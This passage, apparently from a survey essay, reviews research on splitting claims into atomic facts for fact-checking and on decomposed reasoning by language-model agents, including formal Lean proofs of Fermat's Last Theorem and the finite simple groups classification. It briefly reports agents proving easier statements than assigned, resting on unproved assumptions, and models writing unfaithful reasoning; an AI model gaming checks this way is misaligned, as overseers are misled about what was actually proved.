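| Tulu | 91.9% | 83.2% | 95.8% | 88.5% |

Human checkers scored Llama above Tulu on FActScore but below it on D-FActScore. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept each fact accurate, but Tulu was better at telling people apart. The automatic version ranked the models correctly on D-FActScore but missed much of the problem. Llama's D-FActScore was 16.4 points lower than its FActScore when people did the checking, but only 8.9 points lower when the program did. Mix-ups should be rarer in ordinary biographies, since Chiang and Lee chose these names to cause confusion.

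One step in D-FActScore is not a self-contained subtask. Whoever groups the facts by person has to read the whole paragraph, because the way it presents two facts determines whether they seem to be about the same person. Once the groups are matched to articles, the verifier can go back to checking one fact at a time.

Sorting facts by person doesn't help when the false part is the connection between the facts. Chiang and Lee give the deliberately absurd example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both facts are true, but one doesn't cause the other, and D-FActScore would not detect the false connection. Ought's argument about the film banned in China had a similar gap between its subclaims and its conclusion, but Ought had judges check that step.

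A fact-checker can do the same if the splitter keeps the connection as a separate claim, although that claim will be longer and harder to look up. *CompareDR* (2026), which evaluates AI-written research reports, tells its checker to keep a claim's conditions and qualifications and not to fill in missing premises. If a source supports only one part of a claim, the checker must record partial support.

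### How often splitting goes wrong

*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) measured how often splitting distorts a claim in specialist text. A language model answers veterinary questions, quoting short excerpts from journal articles as support, and the paper's system checks the answers. The splitter is given the earlier text back to the last heading, so it can usually tell what "this drug" refers to. The verifier then judges whether the excerpts support each claim.

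VetScore also weights claims by potential harm, whereas FActScore counts every fact equally. A model rates each claim from 1 to 5 for the harm it could do if it were wrong and a vet relied on it. The claim's weight is this rating raised to the power of 2.426, so a claim about a drug dose rated 5 counts about 50 times as much as a claim about an abbreviation's meaning rated 1. The score is the supported claims' share of the total weight.

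The researchers examined how the splitter handled 120 randomly chosen passages, most of them about a sentence long. They found problems in 11, or 9%. Five splits slightly changed the meaning, three left separate claims joined, two contained an unclear reference such as "the same cohort", and one produced uninformative claims. None of the 120 splits left anything out entirely or invented a claim.

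The changes in meaning often involved a lost connection between claims. One passage said that the combination of old age and a structural brain lesion signified a higher risk of early death. The splitter kept that claim but added two that the passage had not made, that old age signified a higher risk and that a brain lesion did. Another passage called the drug ponazuril a credible option because of two of its properties. The splitter listed the properties and the conclusion but left out that the properties were the reason for the conclusion.

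To see how much this mattered, Kartáč and colleagues corrected the 11 splits by hand and reran the other steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of those passages changed by 0.07 on average. Four did not change, and the largest change was from 1.00 to 0.73. Averaged over all 120 passages, the change was 0.006, which is small enough to ignore when comparing language models. But the claim about old age could still mislead a vet who reads a list of checked claims.

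Judging the claims was harder than splitting the text. Veterinary students, recent graduates and practising vets did the judging, with three assigned to each claim. Their agreement was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Like Ought's judges, they worked from short quotes chosen by someone else, here averaging 128 characters, but nobody was trying to deceive them. They found that the excerpts failed to support almost half of the claims. The verdicts of the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, correlated with theirs at 0.78.

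When the same model scored each passage as a whole instead of splitting it, the correlation with the experts' weighted scores was 0.46, compared with 0.76 for the full procedure. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the single score also had to account for harm. The experts had also judged the passages claim by claim, which gave an advantage to a method that did the same.

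## Does splitting a claim make the verdict more accurate?

Splitting a long text into facts gives it a finer score, but it's uncertain whether splitting also makes the verdict on each claim more accurate. The biography of Ingrid Solheim scored 80% when split, but a checker who had to accept or reject it whole would reject it over one wrong date. Even a perfect verifier would have to separate the facts somehow to give the finer score.

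A verifier can compare the whole claim "She published a handbook of Arctic mosses in 1904" with the encyclopedia, or it can check separately that the handbook exists and that it came out in 1904, and then combine the answers. If small pieces are easier to judge, as factored cognition assumes, the combined verdict should be right more often. FActScore compared verifiers with and without retrieval, but every verifier received single facts, so the paper doesn't show whether splitting improves accuracy. Testing that would require giving the same verifier the same claims, whole and in pieces, and comparing both sets of verdicts with human labels.

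### Little gain for a capable verifier

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) ran this test on ten sets of claims that people had checked against documents. GPT-4 first judged each claim whole, then judged each of its atomic facts, usually two to four. In the second case, the claim counted as supported only if every fact was. The test measured balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones, so accepting every claim would score 50%.

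Splitting claims raised GPT-4's score from 75.3% to 75.6%, but it also raised the cost of checking the 13,000 test claims from $107 to $212. On some of the ten test sets, the cost rose as much as fourfold. Among seven smaller verifiers, splitting raised the scores of four by at most 1.2 points and lowered the scores of the other three by up to 3.3 points.

One of their examples suggests why splitting added so little. A sentence in a summary states that airlines consider both the weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the transcript, the expert accepts the excuse about the weather and rejects the one about labour. The sentence contains four atomic facts, one of which is unsupported. A verifier has to consider every part of the sentence to notice this, but it can do so in a single reading.

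Tang and colleagues trained small models to read claims this way. GPT-4 wrote training documents in which each part of a claim needed two sentences to support it, then wrote versions that left the part unsupported by omitting one of those sentences. The best of the small models scored 74.7% on whole claims, which was almost as high as GPT-4's score, and it cost less than a four-hundredth as much. Splitting the claims lowered its score to 73.3%.

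Every claim in this test came with a document to check it against. Tang and colleagues point out that a fact-checker may still need separate facts in order to search for evidence, even if it doesn't need them to judge that evidence.

### Weak verifiers, strong verifiers and long texts

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, included the search. Each piece got its own results from Wikipedia or Google, and an unsplit text got one set of results for the whole. They compared several verifiers and several ways of splitting, including FActScore's, which produces many small facts, and VeriScore's, which keeps only claims that someone could check. The table shows balanced accuracy on single claims from Wikipedia and on longer answers by ChatGPT:

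| Text | Verifier | Unsplit | VeriScore's pieces | FActScore's pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Splitting the Wikipedia claims with FActScore helped AlignScore, a weak verifier that did little better than guessing, but lowered the score of MiniCheck, a much stronger one, by nearly nine points. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and harm strong ones. They cite an earlier test in which it helped when ChatGPT was the verifier and hurt when GPT-4 was. But the pattern doesn't always hold. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest verifier on the ChatGPT answers, and splitting with VeriScore raised its balanced accuracy by two points.

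They explain the results as a trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) be a verifier's accuracy on a claim of complexity *k*. The whole claim has complexity *k*₀, and the pieces have a lower complexity *k*₁. Let *e* be the chance that a bad search spoils the check of the whole claim, and *E* the chance that something goes wrong in the splitting or in any of the searches for the pieces. The accuracy is then

without splitting: *A*(*k*₀) × (1 − *e*)

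with splitting: *A*(*k*₁) × (1 − *E*)

Suppose *e* is 5% and *E* is 15%. If a weak verifier gets 60% of whole claims and 80% of pieces right, splitting the claims raises its overall accuracy from 57% to 68%. If a strong verifier gets 85% of whole claims and 92% of pieces right, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from 81% to 78%, because the extra errors outweigh its small gain on the pieces. Hu and colleagues did not measure *e* and *E*, so the formula explains their results but does not predict new ones. It also leaves out the aggregation rule, which can change a verdict by itself.

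They combined the scores with the harmonic mean, an average that low scores pull down strongly. If a verifier scores three pieces 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the harmonic mean is 0.42, and the text fails because it needs more than 0.5. If it scores eight pieces 0.9 and one piece 0.2, the harmonic mean is 0.65 and the text passes. Cutting the correct part of a text into more pieces can therefore make the text pass despite an error that the verifier scored low.

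Length made a clearer difference than the strength of the verifier. Hu and colleagues built 3,000 texts by joining between one and nine sentences from answers by Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of pieces. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Length of text | Unsplit | 2 pieces | 6 pieces | 9 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
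| 6 sentences | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 9 sentences | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Splitting a single sentence only made the verdict less accurate. For a long text, splitting helped considerably at first, but splitting it into nine pieces was no better than leaving it whole. Nine-sentence texts scored best when split into six pieces, so the average piece was longer than a sentence and much larger than an atomic fact.

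### How bad splits mislead a verifier

Some of the harm comes from poor splitting. Hu and colleagues read cases where the verifier was right about the whole text but wrong after the split. Some splits left out a key detail or the connection between two facts, a problem that also appeared in the veterinary answers. Others contained vague references such as "this event", broke a simple statement into repetitive fragments or changed its meaning.

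According to one text, the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, will depend on its performance in combat and on whether it meets the military's needs. FActScore's method turned part of this into "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which leaves unclear what the factor affects. VeriScore's method dropped the sentence. Both faults are typical, since FActScore's method tends to split text too finely and VeriScore's tends to omit content.

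The results improved when GPT-4o looked for such errors and revised the splits. On the ChatGPT answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the balanced accuracy of FActScore's method rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, compared with 65.3% for unsplit answers. Poor splits therefore caused most of this verifier's loss in accuracy, and the revised splits beat unsplit answers by only 1.7 points.

Even an accurate split can mislead a verifier. In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025) tested 2,495 real claims involving numbers or dates, each labelled true, false or "conflicting". A small Llama model worked through each claim ten times, and a second model, trained for the purpose, picked the most convincing reasoning. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, which counts rare labels as much as common ones. Splitting the claims into yes-or-no subquestions lowered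 it from 53.2 to 51.8 out of 100. When a majority vote of the ten answers decided the verdict instead, splitting made almost no difference (46.2 and 46.4).

Chungkham and colleagues found that some subquestions concerned side issues, and that the model then gave these too much weight. It already tended to do this with whole claims. For example, one claim was that Kenyans abroad had sent home over 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source confirmed the figure and another gave an equivalent amount in US dollars, but the model treated the two amounts as a disagreement and called the claim conflicting. Across its ten attempts, the model also tended to consider different aspects of a claim, which is much of what subquestions are for. A loss of 1.4 points is small, but it gives no reason to add the extra step.

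### The best size of piece

If pieces can be too large or too small, there should be a best size in between. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, looked for it by building claims of known size. They took the atomic facts that people had corrected for FActScore and joined them in pairs, then joined the pairs, and so on up to 16 facts. They also cut single facts into nearly empty statements, such as that a book exists. Their measure of size, which they call atomicity, is

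atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

so a single fact has an atomicity of 0, and a claim with four facts has an atomicity of 2.

They then measured each verifier's confidence, the gap between the probabilities it assigned to "True" and "False". With retrieval, a Llama 3 model was most confident about single facts, an older Llama model about claims with two facts, and a model trained for this task about claims with four. Across all conditions, confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.88. If the best size depends on the verifier, then no fixed way of splitting claims will work best for every verifier, and atomic facts are not always the best unit to check.

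Lu and colleagues therefore trained a small program to decide, for each claim, whether to split it in two and whether to split the results again. They rewarded the program whenever splitting made the verifier more confident. On claims from PerplexityAI with two or four facts, it improved accuracy by an average of 12 points over four fixed ways of splitting. On ChatGPT's claims, confidence rose but accuracy generally didn't. When the verifier used retrieval to check ChatGPT's four-fact claims, the program produced the highest confidence of the five methods but the lowest accuracy, 65% compared with 81% to 89% for the other four.

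The weakest-link rule may explain much of this. On PerplexityAI's two-fact claims, one of the fixed methods was right only 23% of the time with retrieval, far below chance. That can happen when most claims are true and the verifier rejects at least one piece of nearly all of them. A program that makes fewer pieces would avoid many of these false rejections, even if the verifier judged each piece no more accurately. On ChatGPT's four-fact claims, which were mostly false, rejecting nearly everything would have scored well.

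Splitting too little can also make the verdict less accurate. Magomere and colleagues tested the same approach and found that it split each text into only 1.7 pieces on average. On long answers from Bing Chat, it correctly identified 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. An answer with one false detail among many true ones looks mostly correct as a whole, and a search for the whole answer is less likely to find the passage that contradicts the false detail.

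### Giving each piece its own evidence

The size of the subclaims matters less if the verifier gets the wrong evidence for them. Evidence alignment means giving each subclaim the evidence that bears on it, rather than one shared block for the whole claim. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that earlier comparisons got different results partly because they aligned evidence differently.

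The study used 399 rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events. GPT-3.5 split these into 1,169 subclaims using FActScore's instructions, and people checked that each made sense on its own. Each rumour came with news articles published within two days of the event. Three doctoral students read the articles, marked each subclaim true, false or unverified, and highlighted the fewest sentences needed to justify the label. On 300 subclaims that more than one student labelled, their agreement was 0.81 after correcting for chance.

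One rumour said that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. It gave four subclaims:

| Subclaim | Highlighted evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A Germanwings jet has crashed. | A minister said there were no survivors. | True |
| It was carrying 148 people. | It carried 144 passengers and six crew. | False |
| It crashed in southern France. | It came down in a remote part of southern France. | True |
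| It was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. | It was on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. | True |

The rumour as a whole is labelled "true" because the crash mattered more than the exact number of people on board. A weakest-link rule would have rejected it. Akhter and colleagues instead gave the subclaims and evidence to a language model, Qwen3-14B, and asked it for an overall verdict that took account of each subclaim's importance, with no fixed rule for combining them.

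With aligned evidence, the model received the highlighted sentences next to each subclaim. With shared evidence, it received all the articles again after every subclaim. In some runs it also received labels for the subclaims, either the students' correct ones or ones that Qwen3-14B had predicted from the shared evidence. Rumours that nobody could verify, nearly a third of the total, were left out.

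| Evidence | Subclaim labels | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles, claim not split | None | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Shared | None | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Shared | Correct | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Shared | Predicted | 0.434 | 0.441 |
| Aligned | None | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| Aligned | Correct | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| Aligned | Predicted | 0.596 | 0.643 |

The best result, 0.627, needed both aligned evidence and correct labels. In that setting, the model corrected about two of the unsplit run's mistakes for every new one it made. Correct labels with shared evidence raised macro-F1 by only 0.023, which could be chance. Aligned evidence without labels slightly lowered macro-F1 but slightly raised balanced accuracy, so the drop doesn't reliably indicate harm.

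The 0.627 is closer to an upper limit than to what a working fact-checker could expect to score. The students read the articles first, then highlighted sentences to justify their own labels. A sentence picked because it refutes a subclaim already reveals much of the answer, and the correct label reveals the rest. A working system would have to find the sentence without knowing the verdict.

Predicted labels are more realistic, and with shared evidence they lowered the model's score below the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the labels were wrong. Qwen3-14B marked 24% of the subclaims false when only 9% were, and 28% of its "false" labels were correct. With aligned evidence, predicted labels did far less damage, and macro-F1 stayed at 0.596. Presumably the model could use the highlighted sentence to detect a wrong label, which is harder when it has to find that sentence in several articles.

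However, the fall from 0.564 to 0.434 probably overstates the harm. The runs with predicted labels seem to have used only a test set of 240 subclaims from 78 rumours, while the unsplit run used the full set. Repeating all the articles after every subclaim also made the input so long that Akhter and colleagues had to cut off whatever exceeded the model's limit. In addition, only the published prompt for aligned evidence included a warning not to trust the labels blindly.

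They also compared split and unsplit checking on two other sets of claims, with shared evidence and no labels. Splitting lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on 1,181 claims from many fields, each with six to ten sources. On 163 claims about COVID-19, each with one source, the difference was too small to matter. The larger loss occurred where the verifier had more unsorted material to read for each subclaim, as expected from the argument about alignment.

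Most atomic fact-checkers already try to align evidence with each fact by running a separate search for it. But a separate search can still return the wrong passage, and most of the wrong verdicts that Min and colleagues examined came from passages with no direct evidence. When Hu and colleagues searched separately for every piece of a claim, MiniCheck still did worse on split Wikipedia claims than on whole ones. Human readers can align evidence well enough for splitting to help, but these results don't show that search tools can.

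### Systems that report gains

Papers on two systems from 2026 report that better splitting improves fact-checking. They measure improvement differently from the studies above, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) presents a program that checks a split for leftover compound sentences, missing names or numbers, and repetition, and repairs it. On sentences in the style of social media posts, the repairs cut the share of pieces that still combined several claims from 8.7% to 2.2% for one model. Most of the paper's measurements are similar and show that the pieces are better formed, but better-formed pieces don't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. One of the paper's examples is "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline." A tidy split yields "The website went offline", which leaves out when and why, so a verifier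 has less to search for.

Tran and colleagues also report better fact-checking accuracy with splitting. They judged each claim by the majority verdict on its parts, so a claim with two true parts and one false part would pass. This avoids rejecting a true claim because one part was misjudged, as a weakest-link rule would, but it also accepts the partly false claims that splitting is meant to catch. On FEVER, a standard set of claims checked against Wikipedia, their verifier was already right 89.8% of the time without splitting, which left little room for improvement.

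Magomere and colleagues measured verdicts after training a small Llama model to split claims. They rewarded the model when the verifier reached the right verdict and when a larger model rated the pieces as well made. Over six test sets, the trained splitter reached a macro-F1 of 71.8 with 8 pieces per text, compared with 65.5 and 23 pieces for FActScore's instructions. Much larger splitters, given the same instructions but no training, scored slightly lower than the trained one, at 71.1 with 405 billion parameters and 71.3 with 70 billion.

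The training had to balance the two rewards. When the only aim besides correct formatting was to help the verifier, the splitter made fewer, larger pieces, and its macro-F1 on ChatGPT answers to general questions fell from 68.6 to 64.9. Part of the benefit depended on the verifier used in training. With a different verifier, the trained splitter had higher balanced accuracy than an untrained version on four of the six test sets and lower on the other two.

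Every method in that comparison split the text, so it shows that some splits are better than others, but not that splitting beats leaving a claim whole. The results can be compared with those of Hu and colleagues, who used the same verifier and a similar search on the same collection of ChatGPT answers. Balanced accuracy was 56.8% for their unsplit answers and 56.4% for the trained splitter. But the trained splitter had a higher F1 score, 67.2 to 48.1, so whether splitting helped depends on the measure.

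## Decomposed reasoning when the workers are language models

Checking whether a handbook came out in 1904 takes little reasoning, so the success of atomic fact-checkers is weak evidence about the harder work in Mosaic and Relay. Volunteers in those experiments had to decide which subquestions to ask and how to use the answers. Since 2019, researchers have also given this kind of work to language models, which have improved greatly in that time. The models' results help show how much of Ought's trouble came from its volunteers.

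### GPT-2 and a search engine

In 2019, Ought built one of the first such systems using OpenAI's GPT-2, a small model by later standards. Ought tested it on Complex Web Questions, a collection of questions that each need more than one fact. One asks where the river that originates in Shannon Pot ends. A sensible split would ask which river that is and then where it ends. GPT-2 wrote the subquestions, and the system searched Google for each one and combined the answers. Ought reported that the system got about 30% of the questions right.

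Unlike the judges in Ought's experiments, this system could search the whole web, but it still failed on most questions. Moderate error rates at each stage could produce a score that low. A question with two subquestions needs a good split, two good searches and a correct combination. If each of these four steps worked three times out of four, the system would answer 0.75⁴, or 32%, of the questions correctly. Ought did not report how often Google could answer the unsplit questions, so the system's 30% score can't show whether splitting helped.

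GPT-2 was poor at splitting questions. Ought also collected estimation questions, such as how many cells there are in an adult frog. People answered this one by dividing the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. GPT-2 learned to write such splits only after Ought put the examples into a rigid format, and even then its steps matched the human ones just 15% of the time. Some of the other 85% may also have been reasonable, since there is often more than one way to split an estimate. Ought called the two results weak evidence that training models to split questions might be promising.

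### Subquestions in separate contexts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports a better-controlled test, using a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic language model. The paper focuses on faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning a model writes down actually drives its answer. A model may write plausible steps and then give the answer it would have given anyway, which makes the steps useless for checking its work.

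One question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The model first lists subquestions, which might ask how many members each band had and then whether the two numbers are equal. It answers each subquestion that doesn't depend on another in a fresh context, without seeing the original question or the other subquestions. The model then receives these answers, writes them into the remaining subquestions, edits or drops any that need it, and repeats the process until it has enough information. Finally, it answers the original question with all the subquestions and answers in view.

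Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this method with three others on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In the other three methods, the model answered immediately, reasoned step by step, or wrote and answered subquestions in a single context. All four methods used the same 14 example questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a planted mistake | Change in accuracy after a misleading hint |
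|---|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 79.7% | – | −10.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions, one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions, separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

The two subquestion methods differ mainly in how much the model can see while it answers each subquestion, a comparison that Ought's experiments lacked. Hiding the rest lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, or about 45 questions out of 1,200. Badly worded subquestions may have caused some of that loss. Radhakrishnan and colleagues kept adding examples to correct faults they had noticed, including the model's tendency to write subquestions that nobody could answer in isolation.

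The separate copies scored 2.1 points higher than a single copy that answered at once, and iterated amplification requires only that they score higher. But they scored 4.2 points lower than a single copy that reasoned step by step. Their advantage over answering at once also depended on the type of question. They scored six points higher on questions that combine several facts, like the one about the two bands, but 2.3 points lower on elementary science questions.

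The gain in faithfulness was much larger. When the researchers planted a mistake in the written reasoning, the final answer changed 33.6% of the time with separate contexts and 9.6% of the time with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Misleading hints, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, also had far less effect with separate contexts. The separation seems to be responsible, because subquestions answered in a single context were more vulnerable to hints than ordinary reasoning was. With separate contexts, a copy of the model that is asked only how many people were in Guster is not shown the user's suggestion.

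However, when an answer depends on every step, a wrong step makes the answer wrong, as in Relay's longest chain. A model that ignores a wrong step may still get the right answer. Faithful reasoning is easier to check, but someone still has to find the wrong steps.

### Splitting a proof into lemmas

In mathematics, a program can do that. Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs, which are detailed enough for a computer to check every step. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents, all running a version of Claude, wrote it in 11 days. They used Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that arranges a proof as a tree of smaller pieces, much as Mosaic arranged a question.

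*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains the platform with a shorter proof, Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. The theorem states that if you pick any 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 of them, one more than half, at least one of the chosen corners has √n or more chosen neighbours. In an ordinary cube, among any five of the eight corners, at least one has two or more of the others next to it.

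The proof rests on three lemmas about eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space:

| Lemma | What it states |
|---|---|
| Spectrum | The cube has a matrix, with 1 or −1 for neighbouring corners and 0 for all other pairs, in which half of the 2ⁿ eigenvalues are √n and half are −√n. |
| Interlacing | If one cuts a symmetric matrix from N rows to m, along with the matching columns, the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least the (N − m + 1)th largest of the original. |
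| Degree | In a network with a matrix of this kind, some point has at least as many neighbours as the matrix's largest eigenvalue. |

To combine them, keep only the rows and columns of the chosen corners, so that N = 2ⁿ and m = 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. Then

N − m + 1 = 2ⁿ − (2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ⁻¹

The spectrum lemma shows that the 2ⁿ⁻¹th largest eigenvalue of the cube's matrix is √n. The smaller matrix therefore has an eigenvalue of at least √n, by interlacing. The degree lemma then implies that some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours.

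On Prove2Me, an agent can submit this last argument before anyone has proved the lemmas. Chen and colleagues call it a proof-sketch. Lean checks that the theorem follows from the lemmas, and each lemma without a proof becomes an open task. Interlacing is a self-contained subtask because whoever takes it on doesn't need to know that the project involves cubes. A hard lemma can have its own sketch with smaller lemmas. When every lemma has a proof, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

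The judges of Ought's argument about the film banned in China missed the gap in the step that combines the pieces. In a proof sketch, Lean checks that step.

### What Lean checks and what it misses

In a formal proof, one unproved lemma leaves the whole theorem unproved. Human judges couldn't reliably apply this standard to a large project. The Fermat proof uses 29,511 theorems, and if a judge wrongly rejected one sound theorem in 10,000, a flawless proof would have about a 5% chance of passing (0.9999²⁹⁵¹¹). Lean applies fixed rules and gives the same verdict on the same proof every time, so its result is no less reliable for a larger proof.

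But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement attached to it, which may not mean what its author intended. The statement may leave out a condition, for example, or be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements faithfully expressed the intended mathematics.

Prove2Me therefore has people read the final theorem, its definitions and the main milestones before work starts. The agents can add other lemmas without human approval. A false lemma can waste their time but can't lead to a false theorem, because nobody will be able to prove the lemma. In the Sensitivity Conjecture project, one agent built a sketch on a lemma that another agent then disproved. The lemma had left out a boundary condition, and the corrected version completed that branch of the proof.

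To help people who can't read Lean, the platform gives each important statement to another agent, which translates it back into ordinary mathematics. This agent sees the Lean code and the definitions but not the paper or textbook the statement came from. A person then compares the translation with the original. Withholding the source is useful because an agent that knew the intended meaning might write that down and overlook what the code actually means.

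Checking each piece separately can also miss errors in how the pieces fit together. Suppose one agent proves lemma A by assuming lemma B, and another proves B by assuming A. Both proofs are valid, but neither lemma has been established. Prove2Me checked the Fermat theorems one at a time, each against the statements below it, so the team did not treat the platform's "proved" label as final. According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents planned to recompile the whole tree elsewhere, confirm that each proof matched its statement, and check the tree for circular dependencies. The finished proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

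### How much the agents shared

In Anthropic's attempts before Prove2Me, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind the platform, adds that the agents duplicated each other's work. Relay's players had the same problems, although the agents were far more capable at mathematics and programming. Anthropic credits the eventual success to the change of platform. On Prove2Me, an agent could look up which statements still needed a proof, while a Relay player had to work that out from pages of notes. The failed runs still supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate.

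A clear statement to prove also suits how agents cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and do worse as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

The Fermat agents still shared far more than factored cognition strictly allows. They could search the whole collection of statements, and they kept a common plan, posted updates and reviewed each other's work. Some of the most useful contributions depended on this sharing. For example, one agent had estimated that a lemma would take days, and correcting that estimate required information from outside the lemma. On the fourth day, another agent looked at the argument and found that it needed a famous theorem by Kenneth Ribet, which the project listed as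 months of work.

Agents also carried knowledge from one piece to the next. The team had expected one step to take weeks, but an agent completed it in two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because a proof it had written two days earlier already contained the hard part. The pieces were also large. That step included a single proof of 7,300 lines, and the project averaged about 440 lines per theorem, with some 18 minor lemmas inside each proof, which is far more than an Ought judge was allowed to read.

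Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. These checks were less reliable than Lean. On the last day, an agent approved a lemma after arguing that one case would work out. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma. Reviewers had to catch such mistakes by judgment, much as Ought's judges did, but a mistake here could only waste time, because Lean would never have accepted a proof of a false lemma.

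People contributed very little to the mathematics. They wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish one of Barry Mazur's theorems soon.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Human staff did much more in a larger project a few weeks later. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the complete list of the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and together they produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors, eight of whom worked on the mathematics.

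The Chinese news report *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (机器之心, 2026) describes how people and agents divided the work. The staff drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and agents then claimed tasks from a public list. Some agents split theorems, while others searched for existing results, wrote proofs, reviewed statements or merged code. An agent that needed an unproved result could pass it on to another. Engineers kept the system running, and mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles.

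Early on, agents kept proving easier statements than the ones they had claimed. Suppose an agent working on the interlacing lemma added the assumption that all the eigenvalues are different. Lean would accept the proof, but the cube's matrix has only two different eigenvalues, so the lemma would be useless for the Sensitivity Conjecture. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines of code that rested on unproved assumptions like this. Prove2Me guards against this by accepting a proof only if its statement matches the assigned one exactly.

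The project nearly stalled on 13 October, when the team completed only one milestone task even though dozens of agents were still writing proofs. The remaining tasks contained many smaller unsolved problems that had been hidden, and the agents couldn't tell how much of each task they had finished. Axiom split the tasks further and required the agents to explain how the small proofs would combine into the result the project needed. Even with more capable workers, the project still needed to plan in advance how to combine their work.

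Errors in the published mathematics were harder to deal with piece by piece. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that it had to resolve. In one book, a lemma stated that two quantities were always equal, and the agents found a case where they weren't. Replacing the equality with an inequality repaired the lemma but broke a later argument that relied on the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases. An agent that saw only the lemma could not have known that its repair would have this effect.

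The most serious error was in a 1986 proof by John Walter, which assumed that a certain operation on one family of groups always leads back to the same family. The agents found an exception. Walter's conclusion was still true, but the proof needed another route, and Axiom consulted two experts, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. A theory that Solomon had proposed in 1976 provided the key idea. The agents then proved a new result that completed the argument, although Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that didn't need that result.

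### A thousand agents without the platform

Even if organisation matters this much, better models might come to need less of it, and Chen and colleagues couldn't tell from their own projects whether they do. On Prove2Me, six agents formalized a textbook in 151,000 lines over 13 days, using two ordinary subscriptions that cost about $400. An earlier project without the platform needed 30,000 agents and about $100,000 to formalize a textbook in 130,000 lines. But the newer project also had newer models and a different book, and the two costs were calculated differently. Chen and colleagues say that separating the effects would require keeping the model fixed and changing only the platform.

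Anthropic came closer to testing the opposite change. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second Fermat run with a newer model, 1,000 agents and no Prove2Me. One lead agent was told to split the problem and hand out the parts, and the other 999 agents were told to ask the lead about anything unclear. No researcher steered the work, though there were 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first run, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

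These agents had no internet access, so web search can't explain their success. They had a shared database and Mathlib, a large library of theorems already proved in Lean. They used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work, which replaced some of what Prove2Me provides.

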